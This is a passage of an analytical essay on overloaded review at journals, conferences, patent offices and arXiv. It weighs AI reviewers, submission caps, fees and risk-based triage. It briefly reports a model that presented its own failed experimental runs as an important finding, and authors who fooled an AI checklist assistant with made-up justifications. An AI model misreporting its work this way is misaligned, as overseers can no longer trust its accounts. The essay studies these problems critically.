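Referees revised 26.6 percent of the reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked these pairs from referees who adopted most of the suggestions, so that result doesn't represent the average effect.

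The feedback had no significant effect on acceptance rates, which were 32.3 percent for papers with feedback and 30.8 percent for those without. It cost about 50 cents per review, but referees also had to read it and sometimes rewrite their reviews, so each review may have taken longer. The trial is good evidence that AI can make reviews clearer, but not that it lets a referee handle more papers.

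AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and had an AI write reviews. Submissions had doubled to more than 30,000, and the conference recruited over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system took less than a day to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, at a cost of under $1 each.

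The system examined each paper in five passes, covering the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The reviews were clearly labelled, gave no score and did not replace human referees.

Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors. They also found AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Participation was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than committee members.

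Among committee members, 47 percent agreed that the AI had found a problem a person would have had difficulty catching, while 49 percent agreed that it had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. This suggests that the AI and human referees miss partly different errors, so using both should catch more than using either alone. Only 14 percent of members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

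The researchers also planted 783 errors in published papers. The full system found 64 percent of them, compared with 43 percent for a single request for a review. The full system did best on correctness errors, at 76 percent, and worst on significance errors, at 45 percent. The pass devoted to significance had found 53 percent of the significance errors, so the final review left out some that the system had found.

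These figures don't show whether the AI is better than a referee, because no referees reviewed the altered papers. One AI planted the errors and another decided whether each review had found them, so the test may favor errors that language models notice easily. The test also doesn't measure how many of the AI's other criticisms were wrong.

AI reviews may add to the human workload. If three people each spend 10 minutes reading a paper's AI review, the reviews for 22,977 papers take about 11,500 hours to read. Respondents complained about the length of the reviews, which the conference could easily reduce.

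The AAAI system's ability to run code is a step toward the verification that You and colleagues want from AI. In their model, though, modest help isn't enough when review errors vary five times as much as the papers' true value. The conference would have to verify 78 percent of papers to reach a correlation of 0.9 between scores and true value, or 95 percent if each paper is either verified or judged entirely on appearances. In that case, raising the share from 50 to 60 percent would increase the correlation only from 0.53 to 0.58.

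### Searching for prior art

The US patent office uses AI mainly to help examiners search, which takes only 40 to 50 percent of the roughly 20 hours they get for each application. Even if AI reduced search time to zero, the remaining work would take 10 to 12 hours, so examiners could handle at most twice as many applications, not seven times as many. If AI halved the search time, they could handle 25 to 33 percent more.

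Better search can also create work. If an examiner has 20 relevant documents instead of 10, the number of pairs that might support an obviousness rejection rises from 45 to 190. The extra documents should lead to better decisions, but the examiner needs time to read them and explain how they fit together.

To process applications seven times as fast, examiners would have to skim most of them. The patent office grants applications by default, so it would approve most of the ones they skimmed. A journal could at least reject papers it had only skimmed.

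The office's pilot program that sends AI search results to applicants could also save examiners time, because applicants who see that their invention is already known can narrow their claims or abandon the application before an examiner starts work. But applicants might also reword their claims just enough to avoid the documents the search found. To find out which happens more, the office could send results for a random half of applications and compare examiners' hours and final decisions between the two groups.

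If the examiner uses the same search tool as the applicant, both may miss the same document. The examiner's search is a more useful second check if it uses different software or starts from different terms.

AI search has not yet made up for the shortage of examiners. GAO forecasts a large backlog until at least 2031, even after accounting for the office's wider use of these tools. The backlog has fallen recently, but the office raised examiners' workloads during the same period, so the fall doesn't show how much time the tools save.

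### Models that prefer their own work

An AI reviewer may be too generous to work that it could have written itself. That would matter because AI-written work often still has serious faults. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and none met the group's standard for its employees, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Hong published in November 2026.

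In an earlier round of the project, GPT-6 Astra made the kind of mistake that a lenient reviewer might excuse. Its experiment gave other models too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work meeting 65 percent of the requirements still fails the task, because a person has to find and fix each mistake.

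When a strong model compares its own answer with a weaker model's, it should usually prefer its own, so a model's preference for its own work isn't always a bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes early tests for confusing this justified preference with unfair favoritism.

The size of the bias seems to vary a lot. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two models favored feedback from their own model family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, compared with how other models judged it. A third was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. The study used a majority vote among the judges to reduce these differences.

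*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grew with answer length on a medical and a coding benchmark. It was also stronger when the judge recognized an answer as its own. More capable models may be better at recognizing their own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found in an early experiment with summaries that GPT-4 identified its own text much more reliably than two weaker models did.

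Removing the author's name may not help, because the reviewing model can recognize its own style. A journal could use a model from a different company, but it usually doesn't know which model the author used. A panel of different models is safer, although they can still miss the same problems.

If an AI with this bias decides which submissions people review, it will flag too few of those that resemble its own work. Reviewers will then spend more of their time on human-written submissions, even if AI-written ones have just as many defects.

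### Whether the checker needs checking

AI reviewers should be compared with what overloaded human reviewers do now, which may be much worse than a full review. This comparison still applies if, as Naito objected, a person would have to check the AI reviewers' work.

In the overloaded office described earlier, reviewers miss 50 of 100 defective submissions when they hurry through all 2,000. They catch 80 percent of defects in a full two-hour review.

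Suppose an AI flags 200 submissions, including 90 of the defective ones. The reviewers study the flagged submissions in full and skim the rest. This takes 580 of their 2,000 hours, and they miss 28 defective submissions. In the remaining 1,420 hours, they can fully review about 750 of the submissions the AI cleared. If they choose these at random, they catch about three more defective submissions and learn how often the AI is wrong.

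The AI doesn't have to be nearly this good. If the office uses all its hours this way, it matches hurried review when the AI's 200 flags include just 36 of the 100 defective submissions. The AAAI system found 64 percent of planted errors, but that doesn't prove it would reach this threshold, because it listed weaknesses in every paper. An AI used to direct reviewers' time has to leave most submissions unflagged.

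So the objection is too strong as a general argument against AI review. It is more convincing when a single missed error could be very harmful, because the AI may always miss one kind of error even if its average error rate is lower. Overloaded people also miss serious errors, but different people are less likely to miss the same ones. If every journal or patent office used the same model, a submission that got past it once would probably get past it everywhere.

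Submitters can also learn what the AI overlooks. An applicant with access to the same model can run it on a draft and revise the draft until the model raises no objections. Some of these changes will fix real problems, and others will only hide them. A paper by You and colleagues cites a 2024 NeurIPS experiment in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a checklist, but authors could satisfy the assistant with made-up justifications. If an office measures the AI's error rate before submitters know about the AI, the actual rate may therefore be higher a year later.

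## Limiting what enters review

Besides using AI to add review capacity, an institution can reduce the load by charging for submissions, restricting their form or limiting how many each person may send. A clerk or a simple program can apply most of these limits by counting, so they take almost no reviewer time. Submitters can respond by changing whatever the institution counts.

### Fees for size

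Patent offices already charge more for applications that appear to need more work to examine. Naito lists the current fees. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. The US office charges extra for claims beyond 20, independent claims (those that don't refer to another claim) beyond three, and applications longer than 100 sheets. In Japan, an examination costs 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim.

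Charging patent applicants by the number of claims is sensible. In a study of more than 200,000 European applications, those with more claims took longer to examine, whatever the outcome.

When new charges for extra claims took effect at the European office in 2008, applicants responded by filing fewer claims. They kept the same breadth of protection but reduced the "depth" of their claims, which probably means they dropped some of the narrower ones they would have used as fallbacks. This may not have saved examiners much time, because a prior art search for a broad claim will often turn up whatever matters for the narrower versions too.

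Fees can also shift reviewers' work to parts of a submission that are charged less. US applicants pay extra for additional claims but little for additional length, and US patent specifications have been getting longer for more than two decades. Patent attorneys also advise clients to merge several claims into one that lists alternatives. Rewriting an application to reduce its fees used to take an attorney hours, but a language model can now do it in minutes.

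### Limits on claims

Japan's ban on stacked claims had a much clearer effect, cutting their use from about 65 percent of applications to 2.6 percent. The ban also covers utility models, a separate form of protection for inventions, where the share fell from about 25 to 1.5 percent, according to Sonoda & Kobayashi.

The rule is easy to follow because it forbids one specific claim structure that software can recognize. The Japan Patent Office gives applicants a free program that finds forbidden claims before they file. The rule mainly burdens foreign applicants, because many other countries allow these claims. Applicants can still correct a forbidden claim after filing, as long as they do so before requesting examination. If they request examination without correcting it, they can expect a notice of rejection and restrictions on later amendments.

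An applicant can partly get around the ban by writing out the most important combinations as separate claims, but each added claim raises the examination fee by 4,000 yen. The ban and the fee therefore work better together than either would alone. The published figures show how many applicants complied but don't measure how much time examiners saved.

In 2007, the US patent office tried to limit applicants to five independent claims and 25 claims in total as of right. The rule was in the same package as the limits on repeat applications, and the office withdrew it in 2009 after the court challenge, so nobody learned how much examination time it would have saved. The rule would have limited how many ways an applicant could describe an invention, whereas Japan banned a way of writing claims, so it's not surprising that applicants fought the US rule harder.

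### Examination on request

A patent office can also accept every application but examine only those whose owners request and pay for examination. In Japan, about a fifth of applicants never request it. This system could keep many more applications out of examination after a surge like the one in December 2025. At ten claims each, examining all 51,600 of that month's extra applications would cost their owners about 9.2 billion yen. If the applications are mainly defensive, the owners would have a strong reason not to request examination.

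By the time applicants have to decide, they know more about whether the invention will sell. This partly answers Lemley's objection that extra examination time mostly goes to patents nobody will use, because applicants, who usually know the most about an invention's value, remove many of those applications from the queue.

But an application's value to a company doesn't show that it's valid, since a company may pay to examine a weak application that would block a competitor's profitable product. Competitors also have to wait longer to learn whether a pending application will become a patent. And unexamined applications still add to the documents that examiners must search.

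### arXiv's monthly limit

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each person to submitting two papers per calendar month and having three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Before AI, writing a paper took long enough that few people submitted very often, and moderators individually restricted those who did. In September 2026, submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every four or five papers.

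Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submits many low-quality papers and takes up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Gault (2026) of 404 Media quotes him as saying that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

Submissions to arXiv kept growing in October, the first month under the limit. They reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged about 2.8 percent a month. One month is weak evidence of the limit's effect, and submissions might have grown even more without it.

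A limit on submissions per person doesn't limit the total, because the number of people submitting can grow. Suppose that in one month 25,000 people submit one paper each, 5,000 submit two and 1,000 submit five, for a total of 40,000. A limit of two per person removes 3,000 papers. If the number of people submitting then rises by 10 percent, the total goes from 37,000 to 40,700. The limit also doesn't affect the 30,000 people who were already within it, and those who used to submit one paper could use AI to submit two.

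Co-authors can also take turns submitting, because arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. Five colleagues can therefore submit ten papers a month between them. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, points out that arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and that paper mills, which produce papers for sale, can rotate submitters just as easily.

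A limit per person also fails if one person can open several accounts. arXiv made this harder in January 2026 by requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. In May it added a one-year ban for people who submit careless AI-generated work. Gault describes both measures as part of a longer struggle with AI-written spam.

### STOC's limit of five papers

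For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each person to five submissions, counting every paper that lists them as an author. Researchers who have reached the limit can't get around it by having a co-author submit a sixth paper. They can evade it only by leaving their name off, which means giving up the credit.

STOC's two previous meetings each received about 800 submissions. Its *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. Reviewers may have fewer to read, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper as withdrawn if its authors didn't upload a video by November 16.

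STOC's limit of five papers per author probably affected few people directly. If the average paper has three authors, the 1,665 papers list 4,995 authors, counting repeats, and about 1,000 people with five papers each could account for all of them. Most authors presumably submitted only one or two papers, so they could have submitted several more without reaching the limit. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50 and 66 percent this year, and submissions to ICLR tripled to 60,000. STOC grew faster than SODA and ITCS despite its limit, but we can't tell from this how much it would have grown without one.

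STOC's submissions may also have added to arXiv's record month. In its call for papers, STOC told authors to put every paper on arXiv before the November 2 deadline, although its later explanation of the rules says the organizers will post them. arXiv received 1,789 more submissions in October than in September, so even a few hundred additional STOC papers would have made a noticeable difference.

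The video may discourage careless submissions more than the limit of five does. An author has to explain the paper on camera for 20 to 30 minutes. AI may help with the slides, but it can't give the talk. Someone who generated five papers without understanding them would have to learn enough about each one to explain its main ideas. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would take one person about 700 hours, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

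The other rules also make authors more accountable for their papers. Every author must be human, reviewers can see authors' names, and the submissions are public. Authors can ask the program chair for an exception to any rule. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers whether FOCS, another major theory conference, should also limit submissions per person and require videos. The survey closes in January 2027.

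### Removing the reward

An institution that pays for submissions can stop paying. Curl is a widely used program for transferring data, and the project that maintains it used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, ended the payments in January 2026 because a small team was spending too much time on worthless reports, many of them written with AI.

A bounty attracts bad reports when they take little effort to write. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a real flaw and one report in twenty describes one. The average report then earns its author $50, which is too little for a day of work but plenty for ten minutes with a chatbot. Ending the bounty removes this incentive without requiring anyone to decide which reports came from AI.

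Ending bug bounties also removes the payment for skilled researchers, who may look for flaws elsewhere. People who want recognition, or who believe a chatbot's false alarm, still have a reason to report. Few reviewing institutions can remove the reward, because for a patent office or a journal it is the patent or publication itself.

### Naito's admission scheme

Naito combines several of these limits in a scheme called Flow-by-Flow. The institution estimates how much work each submission will create, caps the time its reviewers spend, and makes people wait longer if they submit unusually often or their submissions require an unusual amount of work.

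The estimate uses features that a program can count, such as claims, pages and cited references. The institution divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the results, the score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where the exponents w are weights. Suppose the median patent application has 10 claims, 30 pages and 20 references, and every weight is 1. An application with 50 claims, 120 pages and 80 references scores 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. One with 3 claims, 10 pages and 5 references scores 1, because counts below the median have no effect. Without that rule, an applicant could offset ten times the usual number of claims with a very short description.

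The medians should come from a fixed period, ideally one before generative AI became common. Otherwise, the score would stop flagging long applications once everyone wrote them.

A score of 80 can't mean 80 times as much work, since that would be 1,600 hours for an application that normally takes 20. With weights of one third, the same application scores 4.3, which is more believable. Naito wants each institution to estimate the weights from its records of review time, but nobody has tested the score yet. The US patent office would have particular trouble estimating the weights, because its records may reflect only the hours it allows examiners.

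The cap on review time is simpler. An office might limit full reviews to a total of 100 hours a week and carry over whatever its reviewers don't finish. This protects the reviewers even if the score is wrong, because a submission that takes longer to review uses more of the 100 hours. But it doesn't prevent a backlog. If each week's submissions need 120 hours of review, the office will be more than ten weeks behind after a year.

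To keep the backlog from growing, the office also has to control what joins the queue. Submissions go straight in if their score is below a threshold and the submitter hasn't used up a personal allowance. For the rest, Naito sets out four requirements:

1. The institution must not judge the content. People would need review time to do this, and an AI could make mistakes that submitters learn to exploit.
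2. Admission must not use more reviewer time as more people ask for it.
3. The submitter must pay with the time of a person whose identity the institution has verified. A rich applicant could pay a fee for any number of submissions, and people could use false accounts to get more free ones.
4. Each submission must carry its own cost, so that nobody can clear a thousand at once.

Fees for claims and pages meet every requirement except the third. STOC's videos nearly meet all four, since authors must spend time making each video but reviewers don't have to watch it. They fall short when a reviewer rejects a paper because of its talk, because that is a judgment about content.

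In Naito's example, the submitter waits in person at an office, shows an identity document at the start and end of the wait, and receives a code that admits one submission. The wait might be two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's score to the threshold. With a threshold of 10, the application that scored 80 would require 16 hours, which the applicant could split into several sessions. Naito offers this to prove that a single mechanism can meet all four requirements, and doesn't recommend adopting it.

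Waiting would discourage people who submit many nearly worthless items, but not someone with a valuable one. If a submission is worth $10,000, the submitter's time is worth $30 an hour, and the score is twice the threshold, the base wait would have to exceed 166 hours to discourage the submitter.

A company can also hire people to wait, so money still buys admission. At $30 an hour, 16 hours of waiting costs $480. Getting 50,000 applications admitted a year would take about 440 full-time employees and cost $24 million, which a company the size of SoftBank could afford. A $480 fee would cost the company the same amount, but the office could spend the money on examiners, while the waiting produces nothing. Naito replies that the number of people a company can hire at least sets some limit. That is true, but a fee with a discount for small organizations, which the US patent office already offers,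 seems a less wasteful way to protect poorer applicants.

### The simulated three-year gain

Naito simulated how long the scheme would delay overload compared with only hiring and training reviewers. Across 100,000 random combinations of assumptions, the median delay was three years, with overload typically beginning in year 8 instead of year 5. The scheme delayed overload in 91 percent of cases.

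The simulated institutions start with at least half of their capacity free. Submissions grow by 10 to 27 percent a year, and the work each one needs grows by 10 to 40 percent. Each year, capacity grows by 10 to 20 percent of its starting level without the scheme, but by only 2 to 8 percent with it, because running the scheme takes resources from hiring. The limit on submissions per person holds total submissions to twice the starting level. The score initially cuts load by 50 to 95 percent, but this effect fades over 5 to 50 years as applicants learn to get around it.

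The result depends heavily on these choices.

| Change to the assumptions | Median gain |
|---|---|
| None | 3 years |
| The score cuts load by half at first and is useless after 5 years | 0 years |
| No limit on the number of submissions | 1 year |
| A limit on submissions but no score | −1 year |
| The scheme takes nothing from hiring | 5 years |
| The work per submission doesn't grow | At least 16 years |

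If applicants learned to evade the score within about six years, the scheme would outlast ordinary hiring in fewer than half the cases. Six years is a long time for a published formula to keep working when AI can easily rewrite documents to fit it.

The limit on submissions is the more questionable assumption. The simulation treats a limit per person as a limit on the total, but submissions to arXiv kept rising under a per-person limit, and submissions to STOC more than doubled. If new people keep submitting, an institution's gain may be closer to the one-year gain without any limit. An institution can fix this by also capping the total, but then it has to decide whose submissions to leave out.

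The simulation also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. People might put more into each submission once they can send fewer, which would weaken the scheme. Overloaded reviewers detect fewer errors, and leaving this out makes ordinary hiring look better than it would be in practice.

Even where the scheme works, reviewers can't evaluate everything. In the median case, half of the load exceeds capacity by year 10, compared with 82 percent if the institution relies on hiring. By year 20, more than 90 percent of the load does under either approach.

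Naito concludes that institutions should begin with limits per verified person and a cap on review time, and add the score only if submissions become denser. This order makes sense because the first two measures don't need an untested formula. In fields where submissions grow by 50 to 100 percent a year, the simulated limit alone beats hiring in about 80 percent of cases if it takes no resources from review. This result also assumes that the limit holds down total submissions.

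### Who bears the burden

Limits also stop people who have done nothing wrong. Avasthi gives the examples of a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work, a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis, and anyone with a conference deadline. arXiv counts rejected papers toward the limit, so when a moderator rejects a paper by mistake, the author loses half of the month's allowance. Avasthi argues that if a small group causes most of the trouble, arXiv should restrict that group.

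Some restrictions, such as arXiv's one-year ban, apply only to people who have made abusive submissions. Naito mentions another, a California rule under which people with a record of abusive lawsuits may need a judge's permission to file another without a lawyer. But someone has to examine a person's submissions before deciding that they are abusive, and this takes the time that the institution is trying to save. A limit that applies to everyone is less fair to honest authors, but enforcing it only requires counting submissions.

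These limits also burden some honest authors more than others. A researcher with many colleagues can ask one of them to submit a third paper, but someone who works alone has to wait until the next month, and will have a dozen papers waiting after a year if they finish three every month. Under STOC's rule, a student can lose a chance to submit because a supervisor is already on five papers. Newcomers without contacts may struggle to get the endorsement arXiv requires.

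Requiring applicants to spend time instead of money doesn't remove the disadvantage of poorer applicants, because missing two days of work hurts some people much more than others. Waiting in person is also harder for people with disabilities or those who live far from an office. Naito proposes exemptions for hardship and a maximum wait, and would switch to quotas or lotteries if the necessary wait became excessive.

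His main reply to these objections is that overloaded institutions already ration review, but invisibly. Some submissions wait longer, and others get only a glance. Reviewers without time to read may go by an author's reputation or employer, which hurts newcomers most. Patients and others who rely on the results bear some of the harm too, and they can't complain about a review they don't know was careless.

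This is a good argument against treating unlimited entry as fair, but it doesn't show that any particular limit is fairer. STOC's reviewers, for instance, can now see authors' names and may rely on them more with twice as many papers to read. An institution with an open rule can at least check who loses from it by comparing how often newcomers submit and succeed before and after the change.

The harm from delay depends on what the submitter is waiting for. Courts have less freedom to impose limits because people have a right to have their case heard and sometimes need an urgent decision. In patent law, Naito's scheme would record the legal filing date immediately, so an applicant could wait for examination without losing priority to a competitor. Under arXiv's limit, a researcher who has used up the month's two submissions can't post a third result to establish its date, and someone else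 may publish it first.

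## Ranking submissions and auditing the ranking

Limits on entry rarely reduce submissions to a number reviewers can handle, so someone still has to decide which ones get a full review. *Triage* is any rule for making that choice. Taking submissions in order of arrival is a triage rule, but it uses nothing else the office knows about them.

Suppose an office receives 10,000 submissions, of which 200 are defective. Its reviewers have time for 1,000 full reviews, and a full review catches 90 percent of defective submissions. The office accepts everything it doesn't reject, including submissions nobody reviewed. If the reviewers choose 1,000 submissions at random, about 20 will be defective, and they will catch about 18. If they spread the same hours over all 10,000, each submission gets a tenth of the time. A review that short might catch only 15 percent of defective submissions, but that would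 be 30 of the 200.

Suppose a program scores every submission for risk, and the highest-scoring tenth contains 60 percent of the defects. Reviewers who spend all their time on that tenth see 120 defective submissions and catch 108, six times as many as they would by choosing submissions at random. Even a much worse ranker would beat the quick look at everything, as long as its highest-scoring tenth contained more than a sixth of the defects.

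Even with the ranker, the office accepts 92 defective submissions, and 80 of them are among the 9,000 that nobody opened.

### Where the next hour does the most good

The riskiest submission isn't always the best one to review next. For each submission, the office can estimate how much harm an hour of review would prevent:

(chance of a defect × chance that review catches it × harm if it gets through) ÷ hours of review

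Reviewers should start with the submissions for which an hour of review prevents the most expected harm. Suppose a software project receives one change with a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 bug and another with a 1 percent chance of a $50,000 bug. The first takes 2 hours to review and the second takes 5, and reviewers catch 90 percent of bugs in both. Review prevents an expected $45 of harm per hour on the first change and $90 on the second, so the second should come first even though it is less likely to contain a bug.

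When ranking submissions, it is easy to overlook how likely a reviewer is to catch the defect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises teams to allocate review "where it can change the outcome." A proof that no available referee can follow may be the riskiest paper a journal receives, but an hour spent reviewing it accomplishes little.

Meurer (2009), in *Patent Examination Priorities*, applies similar reasoning to patents. Examiners with limited time will make mistakes, so the patent office should set priorities that minimize the expected harm to society from those mistakes. In Meurer's conjectural example, examiners are too generous with 25 of 100 applications. Fifteen of the 25 applicants deserved a narrow patent and got a broad one, while two deserved no patent and got a broad one. If each of those two patents did 20 times as much harm as any of the others, they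 would account for nearly two-thirds of the total harm. A ranking based only on the chance of an error would not account for this difference in harm.

An institution that rejects submissions by default needs a different ranking from one that accepts them by default. A journal loses little by leaving a hopeless paper unread, so its referees should start with the papers most likely to be good. The patent office grants by default, so its examiners should spend extra time on applications that are both doubtful and likely to matter, such as secondary patents on profitable drugs.

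### Letting a model decide the clear cases

A *deferral rule* lets a model decide the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a person. Suppose that accepting a defective submission costs $10,000, rejecting a sound one costs $1,000, and a review costs $100. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the model should accept a submission by itself when the chance of a defect is below 1 percent, because the expected loss is then less than the cost of a review. It should reject one by itself when the chance is above 90 percent, and a person should decide everything in between.

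A submission that is 95 percent likely to be defective comes first in a risk ranking, but under this deferral rule nobody reads it. Patent offices and courts must give people reasons for their decisions, so they could more easily let a model clear submissions than let it reject them.

Deferral can still send reviewers more submissions than they have time to evaluate. If the model has low confidence on 3,000 of the 10,000 submissions, reviewers with time for 1,000 still have to rank those 3,000. The rule also fails when the model is wrong with high confidence, because those submissions are never deferred to a reviewer.

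Meta, the company that owns Facebook, combines ranking and deferral to review code. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year, and that the lines of code in each change roughly doubled. Meanwhile, reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours. Meta's system, called RADAR, lets some changes go into use without human review if they pass several checks:

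1. Fixed rules exclude certain kinds of code, such as open-source code and code subject to financial regulation.
2. A risk model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident, such as an outage, and compares it with other changes. By default, a change written by a person must be among the safest 5 percent. For AI-written changes, the cutoff is the safest 20 percent, or 50 percent if they come from a source with a good record.
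3. A language model reads the code. It must find no sign of risk and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

A change that fails any check goes to a person. AI-written changes that pass take effect after a delay, during which a reviewer can still stop them.

Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10 percent of changes and catches 60 percent of the changes that cause incidents. The ranker in the hypothetical office performs equally well, so its performance is plausible, at least for software with good records of past failures.

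Meta's RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put about 332,000 into use. Developers later reversed its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. But RADAR selects changes that look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents even if its review adds nothing. If the safest half of all changes caused just 2 percent of incidents, that half's incident rate would be one forty-ninth of the other half's. Meta didn't randomly assign changes to RADAR or to people, so these figures can't show whether RADAR or human review works better.

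Still, the result is good evidence that the ranking works. Experts also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. The reported time savings are harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues say that RADAR cut the median time to finish a change "by over 330%", but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long.

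### Ranking patents by predicted citations

*How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?* (Zheng, 2024) tested whether a machine-learning ranking could improve decisions at the US patent office. The algorithm learned from about 199,000 patents to predict how many later patents would cite each one within four years. Its inputs included the text of the claims, their similarity to earlier patents, and the number of documents the application cited. Zheng trained the algorithm on applications filed between 2001 and 2005 and tested it on applications filed between 2010 and 2013, so that it used only information examiners could have had at the time.

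Rejected applications complicate such a test because nobody knows how often other patents would have cited them. Zheng addressed this by comparing examiners in the same art unit, who receive applications more or less at random. The more lenient half granted 77.6 percent of applications and the stricter half granted 49.5 percent. Zheng then removed the lenient examiners' patents with the lowest predicted citations until the grant rates matched, which eliminated more than a third of their patents.

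| | Strict examiners | Lenient examiners plus algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per patent | 1.79 | 2.55 | +42% |
| Citations per patent, leaving out uncited patents | 3.53 | 4.47 | +26% |

Zheng's main result is the more conservative figure of 26 percent. Examiners also granted about half of the applications the algorithm ranked lowest, and those patents received no citations on average.

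However, patent citations measure influence, and examiners are supposed to judge validity. It isn't surprising that an algorithm trained to predict citations did better by that measure than the strict examiners.

Results from a second algorithm partly address this objection. Zheng trained it only to imitate examiners' earlier decisions, without any citation counts. After it removed the patents with the lowest predicted chance of being granted, the remaining ones still had 17 percent more citations than the strict examiners' patents, again excluding uncited ones. Patents that either algorithm would have refused were also more likely to lapse because their owners stopped paying the renewal fees. But renewals, like citations, are only indirect evidence of validity.

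Some of the first algorithm's predictors would be unacceptable as reasons to refuse a patent. For example, whether the inventor was based in the United States accounted for 1.8 percent of its predictive power. It would be safer to use the score to decide which applications get more time. Zheng also warns against replacing examiners and suggests using machine learning to prompt them to reconsider their decisions. No examiner saw a score during the study, so we don't know from it how examiners would respond to one.

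### A second look at business-method patents

The patent office tried a much simpler form of triage in March 2000, when critics were complaining about patents on online business methods. It chose one category of applications, class 705, for extra review. USPTO's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Intellectual Property Dickinson Unveils New Initiative* (2000) announced the review, along with more training for examiners and closer cooperation with industry.

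Under the program, a second person looked at every class 705 application that an examiner wanted to allow. *Administrative Patent Levers* (Orozco, 2012) quotes the office's description of a review that took about an hour and was meant to "quickly flag issues". The office's separate quality reviewers had been reopening some of these decisions, but they reopened none in fiscal year 2001 and only one in 2002.

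This may not be a success, because an examiner can also avoid having decisions reopened by refusing anything doubtful. The second look applied only to applications that examiners wanted to allow, so it couldn't catch wrongful rejections. Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that the office rejected 64 percent of business-method applications in the last quarter of 2000, up from 44 percent in the first quarter and 38 percent in 1999.

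Patently-O (2005) published later figures from a meeting with the director responsible for these applications.

| Fiscal year | New applications | Decided | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8,700 | 962 | 433 | 45% |
| 2002 | 6,700 | 1,892 | 492 | 26% |
| 2003 | 6,000 | 3,093 | 495 | 16% |
| 2004 | 6,300 | 2,572 | 283 | 11% |

The number of allowed applications rose slightly until 2003, while the number that applicants abandoned rose from 529 to 2,598, so the falling percentages may exaggerate how much stricter examiners became. Many of the applicants who abandoned had probably filed during the dot-com boom, which ended in the same month that the second look began, and some may have run out of money. The director attributed the low allowance rate partly to closer examination and review, according to an update by the law firm Hunton. Orozco thinks the office's measures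 probably contributed. The office had also introduced mandatory searches and hired business specialists, so the effect of the second look alone is unknown.

Meurer points out that a second look takes time that examiners could spend on the backlog. But at an hour each, the 495 second looks in 2003 took only as long as about 25 ordinary examinations, while applications exceeded decisions by almost 3,000. If examiners responded by sending applicants through additional rounds, those rounds could have taken much more time. The office later replaced the second look with a meeting at which the examiner explained the decision to senior colleagues. Patently-O expected allowances to rise above 700 in 2005, perhaps partly as a result.

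It's also unclear whether class 705 deserved the attention. Allison and Tiller's *The Business Method Patent Myth* compared internet business-method patents with patents in general and argued that critics had singled out the internet patents without evidence. The National Academy of Sciences replied that examiners might still be missing prior art, because so much business practice isn't recorded in patents. This objection is hard to test because the records show only the prior art that someone found.

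A broad category also includes many submissions that don't have the suspected problem. IPWatchdog's *Second Pair of Eyes Fails Innovation in the US* (2009) complained that the review covered every invention in class 705, whether or not it was really a business method. A risk score for each application could avoid some of these unneeded reviews, but examiners and applicants would find it harder to understand than a rule about one class.

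The office extended the second look to all technologies in May 2005. Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice* reports that the error rate among allowed applications fell from 5.3 percent in fiscal year 2004 to 4.6 percent in 2005 and declined further over the next three years. The extended program covered less than half of fiscal year 2005, and there was no comparison group, so these figures are only weak evidence that it worked.

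### Learning from reviewers who disagree

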